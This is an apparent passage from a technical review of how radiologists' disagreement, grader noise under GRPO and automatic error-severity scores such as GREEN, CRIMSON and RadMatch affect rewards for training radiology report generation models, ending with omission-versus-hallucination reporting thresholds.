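Kappa, W and tau are different measures, so the rows do not form a ranking. But the two lowest results come from studies whose graders looked at images. A grader comparing two texts only has to decide whether they conflict and how much it matters, while one checking a report against an X-ray must also decide what the X-ray shows.

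### How much of the disagreement is real

The lowest kappas may exaggerate how much radiologists disagree, partly because kappa can be low when some grades are rare, even if raters usually agree. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists evaluated a model's chest X-ray reports and gave the same error grade in 79% of cases, but kappa was lower because most cases had no error. On a question about safety, they gave every case the same label, so agreement and chance agreement were both 100%. Kappa was undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero.

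Rare grades only partly explain the low agreement. The same two radiologists agreed on a report's risk category in only 55% of cases, with a kappa of 0.30 (0.45 weighted). In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled findings on 100 chest X-rays. The lowest kappa for any two of them, adjusted for how common each label is, was 0.12, which for a yes-or-no label means agreement on 56% of the images. The six agreed more on labels that describe a finding than on labels that interpret it, and judging severity requires interpretation.

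Kappa also depends on which cases a study includes. The RADPEER study used only known discrepancies, while the musculoskeletal study used every second opinion for which there was an earlier report. If two readers judge 100 disputed errors, each calls half of them significant, and they agree on 60, kappa is 0.2. Adding 100 trivial differences that both readers call insignificant raises their agreement to 160 of 200 cases and kappa to 0.47, even though neither reader has changed a judgement.

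The large number of raters also makes the RADPEER result look worse than it is, because one dissenter among the 21 is enough to prevent unanimity. If each rater had a 5% chance of dissenting on any case, about two-thirds of the cases would have at least one dissenter.

Disputed cases may matter more for a reward, however, because the reports a model samples for one image often share most of their content. The grader has to judge the small differences that remain.

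Finally, plain kappa treats a one-grade difference as complete disagreement. Suppose two readers sort 90 errors into minor, moderate and major, and each uses every grade 30 times. They agree on 50 errors and are one grade apart on the other 40. Plain kappa is 0.33. Quadratic weighting squares the distance between grades, so a one-grade difference counts a quarter as much as a two-grade difference, and kappa rises to 0.67. Lyo and colleagues found a similar gap.

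Small disagreements between readers can still affect patients. *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules* had five readers choose follow-up categories for lung nodules on CT. Fleiss' kappa was 0.44 and the average weighted kappa was 0.61. Yet pairs of readers recommended different follow-up in 39% of comparisons, and the paper classed the difference as major for the patient's management in about 27.5% of all comparisons.

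The evidence suggests that radiologists can rank errors by severity fairly well but often disagree about which errors are severe enough to count as "clinically significant". A reward based on a single cut-off will be noisier than one based on several ordered grades.

### How many graders a reward needs

Averaging several graders can produce a reliable grade even when any two of them often disagree. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the improvement:

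$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rater, the share of the variation in that rater's grades that reflects real differences between cases, and $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters' grades. If $\rho_1$ is 0.2, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, and reaching 0.8 takes sixteen raters (3.2 / 4). If $\rho_1$ were 0.62, the weighted kappa in the study of report revisions, averaging three raters would give 0.83.

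Kappa only approximates reliability. The approximation is best for two-grade scales and for quadratic weighted kappa, where the value is close to the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability. It is worse for unweighted kappa on scales with more than two grades. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so a value measured on disputed cases may not hold for ordinary ones.

The formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If every radiologist in a department tends to dismiss small nodules, averaging their grades won't correct that bias. Running one automatic scorer sixteen times can't replace sixteen raters, because each run repeats the same systematic mistakes.

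Sixteen radiologists could grade a few hundred or a few thousand errors, though not a whole training run, and researchers could use the average grades to build or check an automatic score.

Adding graders also can't correct for a reference report that may be wrong. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), eight neuroradiologists took part in blind double readings of 119 randomly selected scans. The two readings contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases and differed on the location or severity of a finding in another 9.2%.

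### Grader noise under GRPO

GRPO can magnify disagreement between graders. Suppose each report's reward is its true quality $q_i$ plus a grading error $e_i$, and the two are unrelated. The advantage is then roughly

$$A_i = \frac{(q_i-\bar q)+(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where the bars are group averages and $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and of grading error within the group. If all the reports are equally good, the quality terms vanish. Only noise remains, and dividing by its standard deviation scales it up to the size of a real difference.

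If a grader wrongly finds a significant error in 5% of good reports, about a third of groups of eight equally good reports will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). When there is exactly one, the flagged report gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. A group with one dangerous report and seven good ones would get the same values. Cutting the penalty to a hundredth of its size would not change these advantages.

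Random false alarms make training slower and less stable, but the updates they cause cancel out over many groups. The updates don't cancel out if the false alarms depend on wording. For example, a grader that is more likely to wrongly flag "opacity" than "haziness" will teach the model to avoid the word "opacity", whatever the X-ray shows.

A score's reliability on a test set can also overstate its reliability within a GRPO group, because reports on different patients vary more than reports sampled for one patient. Suppose a score has a true variance of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.2 on a test set, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If the true variance within a group is a tenth as large and the noise variance is the same, reliability within the group is 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29.

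*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, derives a related lower limit on the error in GRPO's estimate of each update. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it, all else being equal.

A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and uses each reward minus the group's average. In the example above, with a penalty of 1, the flagged report would get −0.875 and the others +0.125. With a penalty of 0.1, these values would be a tenth as large. The false alarm still pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the effect now shrinks with the penalty.

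According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), the division makes training more stable by reducing the influence of prompts whose rewards vary widely. But it also puts extra emphasis on very easy and very hard prompts, whose groups *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as nearly unanimous. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. In large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of outputs that pass. An improvement at a 95% pass rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as one at 50%, whereas Dr. GRPO counts them equally. If most reports have no significant error, a reward for avoiding such errors will often have a high pass rate, and a few false alarms can then decide the direction of an update.

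### Ways to handle disagreement

Researchers already use panels to evaluate models. After the first round of reviews, Sharma and colleagues had their three most senior radiologists reconsider every case in which any reviewer had found a critical error. The share of reports with critical errors fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for the model and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original radiologists. The ratio of the model's rate to the radiologists' therefore rose from about 1.5 to about 2.6. The second ratio is imprecise because it rests on roughly 17 model reports and 7 radiologist reports with critical errors, but the change shows that the grading method can affect the comparison as well as the error rates.

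A panel's majority vote discards information. If two of five radiologists call an omission significant, the vote records it as insignificant. An automatic score could learn to predict the share of radiologists who would call an error significant and, in this case, apply 40% of the full penalty. Keeping every grade, not just the average, would distinguish an error that everyone calls moderate from one that half the panel calls harmless and half calls dangerous. A designer might want to penalise the second more heavily as a precaution. This remains a proposal for radiology rewards, though related methods exist for language models in general. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes earlier work that uses several reward models to estimate uncertainty or penalises uncertain rewards. It also adds its own correction when GRPO updates the model.

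Another approach is to estimate how often graders are wrong. In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) propose a method for this, the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate (BIRAR). Three reviewers each reread a few hundred scans. The method then applies Bayes' theorem to the pattern of agreement to calculate how probable each true grade is, given the original reader's grade and a reviewer's grade. Every other scan needs only one review, which the method converts into probabilities for the true grade.

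For example, suppose the original reader graded a knee ligament as normal and the reviewer grades it as moderately injured. In the paper's simulation, there is a 60% chance that the reviewer is right, a 34% chance that the original reader is right, and a 6% chance that the injury is severe and both are wrong. Ordinary peer review would record one error by the original reader, whereas BIRAR records 0.66 of an error, which is the probability that the original reader was wrong.

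The simulation compared methods of estimating error rates, using 100 imaginary radiologists with a true error rate of 17% and 9,000 reviews per method. Single reviews overestimated the error rate by 9.4 percentage points, because reviewers' own mistakes counted against the radiologists. A majority vote of three overestimated it by 2.9 points, and BIRAR underestimated it by 0.6 points. BIRAR worked well once it had more than about 100 scans with three reviews.

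That paper gives no results for BIRAR from real peer review or model training. BIRAR needs separate estimates for each kind of abnormality and works best with a small, stable panel. Its standard comes from the panel's consensus, so it cannot detect a mistake the whole panel shares. BIRAR could be adapted for a severity reward by replacing the injury grade with the severity of the error. Three radiologists could then grade a few hundred errors and one could grade the rest, but this adaptation has not been tested.

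BIRAR uses one set of probabilities for the whole panel, though a more detailed model would estimate each rater's habits. In the MAIRA-X study, residents tended to call more errors significant than senior radiologists did, so a resident's "significant" might deserve less weight. A simpler precaution is to have the same grader score every report in a GRPO group. If that grader takes the same extra amount off every report, subtracting the group's average removes that deduction.

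The remaining option is to give contested errors less weight. Results from Lyo and colleagues offer some support. GPT-4's severity labels had an F1 of 0.66 against the radiologists' labels overall, but 0.95 on the 57 differences that all three radiologists classified alike, so an automatic score may be most trustworthy where radiologists agree. However, those 57 were only 38% of the 149 differences, and using only unanimous cases would discard most of the data. Contested errors can also be important, since a faint nodule that radiologists disagree about because it is hard to interpret may still be an early cancer.

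Discounting contested errors also works poorly with standard GRPO. If the reports in a group differ only by a contested error, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels the discount. The designer would have to drop the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or skip groups whose rewards differ by less than the grader's usual scoring error.

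## Automatic scores that weigh errors by severity

Researchers have tried to automate error grading with language models, guided by reports that radiologists had already marked. Most of them started with ReXVal, which pairs each of 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR with four reports on other patients. Each of the four was the closest match to the reference by one of four older scores: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph and CheXbert.

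ReXVal's six radiologists counted errors in six categories:

- a finding that the reference report does not support
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity, such as a "large" effusion that should be "small"
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

The radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, so each produced 12 numbers per candidate. Corbière and colleagues report that the average candidate had 1.64 errors, of which 1.17 were significant.

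Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, criticise the dataset for recording these counts without the reasons behind them. A score designed to reproduce the counts therefore has no information about why one missing nodule mattered and another did not. They also point out that the categories do not clearly cover a wrong measurement, a contradiction within the report or a possibility stated as a certainty.

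In this section, a "hallucinated finding" is one that the reference report does not support, even if the images do.

### GREEN

Ostmeier and colleagues taught a fairly small language model to fill in the same form as the ReXVal radiologists. They assembled 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports from six public datasets, making the candidates in five ways that ranged from random pairing to changing the size or location of a finding. GPT-4 listed each pair's matching findings and its significant and insignificant errors. A model with seven billion parameters then learned to reproduce GPT-4's answers. A program reads the counts from the model's output and computes the score:

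$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E_{\text{sig}}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matched findings and $E_{\text{sig}}$ is the total number of clinically significant errors across all six categories. Insignificant errors don't affect the score. If no findings match, the score is 0. Three matched findings and one significant error give a score of 0.75.

The formula improves on a plain error count by ignoring trivial mistakes, but it gives all significant errors the same weight. An error also lowers the score less when the report contains more correct findings. A report that misses a tension pneumothorax scores 0.67 if it has two matched findings and 0.90 if it has nine, although the danger to the patient is the same.

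On ReXVal, GREEN's tau with the radiologists' total error counts was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for RadCliQ and 0.35 for BLEU. Counting the errors GREEN's model listed, without applying the formula, gave a tau of 0.79. Some of that gap is expected because a count should track another count better than a ratio does. Ostmeier and colleagues also asked two radiologists to choose between pairs of reports. The formula matched their preference in 62% of cases and the error count in 57%, but the confidence intervals (49% to 75% and 43% to 70%) are too wide to show which is better.

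### CRIMSON

CRIMSON, by Baharoon and colleagues, replaces the categories "significant" and "insignificant" with four tiers. A language model, GPT-5.2, first lists the abnormal findings in both reports, then assigns each one to a tier using a rubric that the team wrote with cardiothoracic radiologists.

| Tier | Weight | Examples on a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
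| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck), correctly placed device |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Degenerative changes in the spine, tortuous aorta |

The model also receives the patient's age and the indication (the reason for the scan) when available, so calcification of the aorta can have a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old and 0.5 in a 25-year-old. Expected findings get no weight because radiologists differ so much in whether they mention them. CRIMSON leaves out normal findings for the same reason.

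Next, the model compares the two lists to find omissions and hallucinated findings. For each finding that appears in both, it checks eight attributes: location, severity, shape, measurements, certainty, change over time, underinterpretation and overinterpretation. The penalty for an attribute error is 0.5 if the error could change the patient's care and zero otherwise. For example, putting a finding in the wrong lung is significant, but writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. A measurement error counts if it exceeds 2 mm for a lung nodule smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger nodule.

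Each matched finding $i$, with weight $w_i$ and total attribute penalty $a_i$, earns partial credit. The credits add up to

$$C = \sum_{i} w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + a_i}$$

If $W$ is the total weight of the findings in the reference and $F$ is the total weight of the hallucinated findings, the score is

$$\text{CRIMSON} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C-F}{W} & \text{if } W > 0 \text{ and } C \ge F \\[2ex] -\dfrac{F-C}{1+F-C} & \text{if } C < F \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } W = 0 \text{ and } F = 0 \end{cases}$$

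A perfect report scores 1. A report that calls an abnormal X-ray normal scores 0, and one whose hallucinated findings outweigh its correct ones scores below 0.

Suppose a reference report lists a tension pneumothorax (1.0), a moderate effusion (0.5) and a cervical rib (0.25), so the severity weights sum to $W = 1.75$. Candidate A omits only the pneumothorax. Candidate B omits only the cervical rib but adds a nodule (0.5) that is not in the reference.

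| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched findings | Effusion, rib | Pneumothorax, effusion |
| Significant errors | Missing pneumothorax | Hallucinated nodule |
| GREEN | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |
| CRIMSON | (0.75 − 0) / 1.75 = 0.43 | (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.75 = 0.57 |

GREEN gives the two reports the same score, assuming its model classifies the missing rib as insignificant. CRIMSON gives a higher score to the report that mentions the pneumothorax, which most doctors would presumably prefer.

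If Candidate B contained a second hallucinated nodule, its score would fall to 0.5 / 1.75, or 0.29, and the report that misses a tension pneumothorax would score higher. By these weights, one missed tension pneumothorax is as bad as two missed nodules or four missed cervical ribs. The tiers came from radiologists' judgement, but Baharoon and colleagues do not derive the ratios between them from data on harm to patients.

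Attribute errors carry a light penalty. If a candidate report is correct except that it puts the tension pneumothorax on the wrong side, the pneumothorax still earns two-thirds of its credit (1 / 1.5), and the report scores 0.81. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit because such a report still draws a radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That is reasonable if a radiologist checks the draft, but without a check, a doctor might treat the wrong side of the chest.

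The negative branch keeps the score above −1 however many findings a candidate hallucinates. For a candidate with no correct findings, one hallucinated nodule gives −0.33, two give −0.50 and three give −0.60, so each further nodule lowers the score by less than the one before. A hallucinated nodule also lowers the score much more when the reference report is normal. A correct normal report scores 1, and adding one nodule takes it to −0.33, a drop of 1.33. The same nodule lowered Candidate B's score by only 0.29. An average CRIMSON score therefore depends heavily on how many patients in the test set are healthy. The larger drop matters less for GRPO, which compares reports on the same patient and rescales the differences.

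### RadMatch

CRIMSON's language model extracts, matches and grades findings in a single response, which makes mistakes hard to trace. Corbière and colleagues split the work into stages in RadMatch and store each stage's result for radiologists to inspect.

A language model first reads each report separately and lists all its findings, including normal ones. For each finding, it records the side, measurements and any change since an earlier scan, and assigns a tier: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The tiers adapt the American College of Radiology's guidance on findings that need prompt communication. The model then matches findings that concern the same thing, even if the reports contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" matches "no pulmonary edema", so the contradiction counts as one error rather than an omission plus a hallucinated finding.

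In the last stage, fixed rules compare properties such as side and change over time, while the language model judges others, such as location, extent and diagnosis. A match becomes an error only if it has a major difference, meaning one that would change the patient's care. Each error takes the highest tier of the findings involved. The main score is the number of errors above the routine tier, so lower is better.

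The paper illustrates this with a patient whose doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs.

| Reference report | Candidate report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Critical error |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Urgent error |
| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right middle lobe | Urgent error |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right effusion, moderate left effusion | Minor difference |
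| Mild enlargement of the heart | Mild enlargement of the heart | Correct |
| Stable wear in the spine | Worsening wear in the spine | Routine error, not counted |

The candidate has three significant errors. CRIMSON would miss one of them, because it drops normal findings and "no pulmonary embolism" is a normal finding. But the doctor ordered the scan to check for an embolism, and a report that doesn't mention one doesn't answer that question. RadMatch gives a normal statement a high tier if it answers a serious question in the indication. Omitting any other normal statement is not penalized, so reports don't lose points for the differences in style that led Baharoon and colleagues to exclude all normal findings. The method needs the indication, because without one the extraction model treats "no pulmonary embolism" as routine.

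RadMatch is also stricter about attributes. A tension pneumothorax on the wrong side counts as a full error, and so does "possible pneumothorax" when the reference states a critical pneumothorax as definite.

However, RadMatch's main score would not separate the two candidates in the earlier example. Candidate A's one critical error and Candidate B's one notable error each add 1 to the count. The missing rib adds nothing, because RadMatch treats harmless anatomical variants as normal. The stored tiers would make it easy to apply weights like CRIMSON's, but the alternative scores that Corbière and colleagues test only change how severe an error must be to count. Counting only critical and urgent errors, for instance, lowered the tau with radiologists' significant-error counts on body CT from 0.45 to 0.30. This result is little evidence for or against weights, because the radiologists' counts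 also treated all significant errors alike.

### Agreement with radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON with the significant-error counts in ReXVal, using four sets of 50 candidates. CRIMSON's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 and GREEN's from 0.62 to 0.70, so neither formula was clearly better. The evidence for weighting is stronger in the error totals. A plain count of the errors that CRIMSON found had a tau of 0.72 to 0.74, and weighting the errors by tier raised this to 0.77 to 0.80. The confidence intervals overlap, but tau improved in all four sets, probably because weighting discounts trivial errors. ReXVal's radiologists recorded only whether an error was significant, so their counts cannot be used to test whether a tension pneumothorax should weigh twice as much as a nodule.

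RadPref tests the tiers more directly, because its three radiologists labelled errors with the same kind of categories. When CRIMSON and a radiologist found the same error, their tiers matched 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring tiers.

CRIMSON passed all 30 cases in RadJudge, a test in which a score has to rank candidate reports in the order that three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on. The next best score, GREEN, passed 10. But the team that developed CRIMSON also wrote the test, and its ten categories closely follow CRIMSON's design. One category has three cases that change the patient's age or indication. Most of the other scores never receive this information, and all of those scores failed all three cases. RadJudge confirms that CRIMSON works as its designers intended, but it is weak evidence that CRIMSON would beat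 other scores on cases chosen by someone else.

Corbière and colleagues ran a broader comparison on four datasets: ReXVal, RadPref, their own MetricEval-BodyCT, and RadEvalExpert, which has 624 candidate chest X-ray reports generated by three models. The table gives the tau between each score and the radiologists' counts.

| Score | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors |
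|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

RadMatch has the highest tau on every dataset. On ReXVal and on significant errors in body CT, it agrees with radiologists about as well as they agree with each other. On total errors in body CT, its agreement is lower (0.53, compared with 0.69 between radiologists).

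A few other results make RadMatch's lead less impressive. The number of words in the candidate has a tau of 0.59 on ReXVal, about the same as GREEN, and 0.24 on RadEvalExpert, about the same as CRIMSON. Scores can evidently do fairly well on these datasets by tracking length. On MetricEval-BodyCT, where a patient's three candidates have similar lengths by design, the word count's tau is 0.02. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert also shrinks, from 0.27 to 0.10, when candidates are compared only with others for the same patient, as they are in GRPO. On RadPref's overall quality ratings, rather than its error counts, RadMatch and CRIMSON both reach 0.64. Because RadMatch uses whole-number counts, it gave both candidates the same score in 26 of the 100 pairs. CRIMSON's finer scale mostly avoids such ties.

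### One prompt or several stages

Corbière and colleagues also used a single prompt to have the language model behind RadMatch count the clinically significant errors in a candidate report. These counts agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did, with a tau of 0.81 against RadMatch's 0.79 on ReXVal, and 0.42 against 0.45 for significant errors in body CT. For total errors in body CT, the single prompt was clearly better, with a tau of 0.66 against 0.53.

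The single prompt asked for significant errors, but the model seems to have counted nearly all errors. On MetricEval-BodyCT it reported an average of 2.40 per candidate, whereas radiologists found 2.64 errors in total and only 0.77 significant ones. Its counts correlated about as well with the radiologists' insignificant errors (tau 0.46) as with their significant ones (0.42). RadMatch reported 1.15 significant errors per candidate, and its tau was 0.45 with significant errors and 0.17 with insignificant ones. A single prompt may be enough to rank whole reports, but a reward that depends on severity seems to need the separate stages, at least with this model.

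The stages also let radiologists check individual decisions. Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 decisions in 60 studies, mostly CT. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted were errors. They disagreed with RadMatch more often about severity. Of 100 errors that RadMatch called significant, the radiologists kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also raised 10 errors from insignificant to significant and added 3 that RadMatch had missed. By their count, 88 errors were significant, and RadMatch had called 75 of those significant.

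These figures may make RadMatch look better than it is, because the radiologists saw its decisions before making their own and only one of them reviewed each study. Its mistakes also partly cancel out, since 100 is not far from 88. Its count was within one of the corrected count in 53 of the 60 studies. For a reward, though, it matters which report in a group gets the false alarm, and a correct total does not show that.

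A reward should also give the same report the same score each time. In repeated runs on ReXVal, RadMatch's count stayed the same for 99.5% of the candidate reports, while CRIMSON's score stayed the same for 62%. On body CT, the figures were 76% and 19%. Most of CRIMSON's changes were small, but GRPO can magnify them when a group's reports are nearly equal.

The choice of language model made less difference. With RadMatch, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with radiologists about as well as Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on two consumer graphics cards. A team does need to use the same model throughout, because the models that agreed best with radiologists counted different numbers of errors on ReXVal, averaging from 1.40 to 1.62 per report. When Gemma processes many reports in parallel, RadMatch takes about 0.6 seconds per chest X-ray report and 4 seconds per body CT report. At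 that speed, grading the 1.2 million candidates in a training run like Gundersen and colleagues' would take the two cards about eight days for chest X-rays and eight weeks for CT.

### Simpler scores and other kinds of scan

Detailed rubrics do not always help. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on three general-purpose language models. It used RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and has expert ratings from 0 to 5 for each report, and chest X-ray reports from the RadEval project, which also produced RadEvalExpert. The paper's own score, VERT, asks the model to list errors as GREEN does and then to give an overall accuracy score directly. Tau on RaTE-Eval was 0.43 to 0.45 for VERT, 0.34 to 0.43 for GREEN and 0.22 to 0.30 for CRIMSON. The order was the same on the chest X-rays.

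Baharoon and colleagues acknowledge that CRIMSON's rubric is specific to chest X-rays. This could explain its result on RaTE-Eval, but not its result on the chest X-rays. These results also conflict with the RadMatch comparison, in which CRIMSON did better than GREEN, even on body CT. This may be because Bologna and colleagues ran GREEN's prompt on large general models, while the RadMatch comparison used GREEN's own small model. If so, the language model may matter more for GREEN than for RadMatch.

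A score that agrees well with experts' error counts may not agree well with their judgements of overall quality. A sum of the errors listed under GREEN's prompt had a tau of 0.51 to 0.56 on the chest X-ray dataset, where experts counted errors, but only 0.19 to 0.25 on RaTE-Eval, where they rated whole reports. Bologna and colleagues also gave the model a weighted formula and asked it to calculate the score itself. On the chest X-rays, this did worse than any of their other prompts, which suggests that the arithmetic is better left to ordinary code.

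To test the language models, the team planted one, two or three errors of one type in reports from RaTE-Eval. The models found most of the hallucinated findings but undercounted omissions whenever there was more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini and GREEN's prompt, the tau between planted and detected errors was 0.91 for hallucinated findings and 0.75 for omissions. A reward with this weakness would penalise a model too little for leaving out a second or third finding, and so favour reports that are too short.

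### Serious errors and harmless changes

A high correlation can hide how a score goes wrong. A score may miss serious errors or penalise harmless changes of wording, and a reward needs to avoid both. Li and colleagues built ReEvalMed to test for these two failures separately. A language model made one targeted change to each of a set of chest X-ray reports, and clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. In half of the pairs, the change is clinically significant, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm. In the other half it is harmless, such as describing a breathing tube as "within 0.9 cm" of the point where the windpipe divides instead of "within 1 cm".

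On a scale from 0 to 100, GREEN gave reports with serious errors an average of 74.3 and reports with harmless changes an average of 74.8. BERTScore gave the reports with serious errors the higher average, 97.3 to 93.0. Li and colleagues conclude that existing scores cannot separate the two groups, but their design exaggerates the problem. They kept most of the surrounding report in the pairs with serious errors and often cut the harmless pairs down to the altered statement. Because of its formula, GREEN gives 75 to a report with three correct findings and one serious error, even if its model has judged everything correctly. In a harmless pair with only one finding, a false alarm gives 0, so an average of 75 could mean that GREEN wrongly flagged a quarter of such pairs.

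Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, turned the same 400 pairs into a yes-or-no test of whether the candidate contains a significant error. For GREEN and CRIMSON, they chose the cut-off that gave the best balance on the test set itself, which favours those scores. They also tested general language models, using either a single prompt for the whole task or separate prompts for finding the differences and judging their severity.

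| Judge | Serious errors caught | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1, one prompt | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, two prompts | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one prompt | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two prompts | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, one prompt | 96.5% | 8.0% |

GREEN does about as well as chance. CRIMSON is much better balanced, which is good independent evidence for its rubric. Most of the general models catch nearly every serious error but also label many harmless changes significant. RadMatch also tended to overrate severity in its audit, where radiologists lowered 25 of its severity ratings and raised 10. Some of the harmless labels are debatable, though. ReEvalMed labels a change from "a possible infiltrate is suggested" to "an infiltrate is likely present" as insignificant, but some doctors might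 act only on the second wording.

Splitting the task into two prompts did not reliably help. It made GPT-5.1 more tolerant of harmless changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less tolerant. A prompt that suits one model can therefore make another worse, though these models are about a year old and newer ones may be better balanced.

In GRPO, penalizing harmless changes could do as much damage as missing serious errors, because it would train the model to prefer some wordings over others. If a model sampled eight correct reports that differed from the reference only in wording, a judge that accepts 42.5% of harmless changes would flag four or five of them. A judge like CRIMSON would flag one or two, but it would also miss a quarter of the serious errors.

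Lu and colleagues tried to improve the balance by training small judges on 4,000 synthetic pairs, half with serious errors and half with harmless changes. Before training, MedGemma-4B caught 49.0% of serious errors and accepted 9.0% of harmless changes with one prompt. After training, it caught 75.5% and accepted 80.0%. This matches CRIMSON, and the model is small enough for a hospital to run itself. The gain may not fully carry over to other reports, because the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyse the ReEvalMed test pairs before writing the instructions for the synthetic errors, although it barred the model from reusing or paraphrasing those pairs.

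## The cost of a missed finding and of an invented one

Even with a judge that caught every serious error and ignored every harmless change, the designer of a reward would still have to decide how heavily to penalise an omission compared with a hallucinated finding. The choice matters most when the model is unsure. If an X-ray shows a faint shadow that might be a nodule, the model can mention it or leave it out, and the two penalties determine which option scores better on average.

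### The reporting threshold

Suppose a reward gives credit $a$ for a correct finding, subtracts $b$ for an omission and subtracts $c$ for a hallucinated finding, meaning here a finding that the reference report does not contain. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference report contains the finding. Stating it then earns $pa - (1-p)c$ on average, and leaving it out earns $-pb$. Stating it pays when

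$$p > \frac{c}{a+b+c}$$

With a credit of 1, an omission penalty of 3 and a hallucination penalty of 1, the threshold for mentioning a finding is a probability of 1/5. If a model gives the shadow a 30% chance of being a nodule, the expected score is −0.4 for mentioning it and −0.9 for leaving it out, so the model should mention it. Models don't calculate this explicitly, but training reinforces whichever choice scored better on similar images, which should have much the same effect over many cases.

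The threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $a+b$. Increasing the credit for correct findings therefore lowers the threshold for reporting as much as increasing the penalty for omissions by the same amount, and multiplying all three numbers by ten leaves it unchanged.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on language models in general, covers the case where silence carries no penalty. It proposes tests in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. A penalty of 9 points, for example, sets the threshold at 90%.

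Doctors can use the same relation in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, if radiologists wanted a report to mention any pneumothorax with a probability above 10%, $a+b$ should be nine times $c$.

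### Thresholds in published scores

The papers behind the main scores do not report thresholds, so the ones below are new calculations from the published formulas.

RadHiera, the model that writes both findings and impression, has a reward term for the impression that takes severity into account. For each condition, Du and colleagues give +1 for a correct diagnosis, −1 for an omission and −1 for a hallucinated one, and multiply all three by a severity weight $w$. The threshold is $w/3w$, or one third, for every condition. A large weight makes pneumothorax count for more when the reports in a group also differ in other ways, but it does not make the model any readier to report a pneumothorax than a trivial finding. To do that, the weight would have to multiply only the credit and the omission penalty. The threshold would then be $1/(1+2w)$, which is one third for a weight of 1 and one ninth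 for a weight of 4. (RadHiera's full reward also scores wording, clinical content and consistency between the two sections, and these terms can shift the threshold.)

The CRG score, which Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025), in *CRG Score*, propose both for testing CT models and for training them, does favour reporting. It starts from a requirement that two useless reports, one that calls everything normal and one that lists every possible abnormality, receive the same score. If $T$ is the total number of labels in the test set and $A$ is the number that are positive, this gives

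$$a = b = \frac{T-A}{2A}, \qquad c = 1$$

Substituting these into the threshold gives $A/T$, the average prevalence of an abnormal label. On the CT-RATE dataset of chest CT scans, 10,535 of 54,702 labels are positive, so a finding is worth stating when its probability exceeds about 19%.

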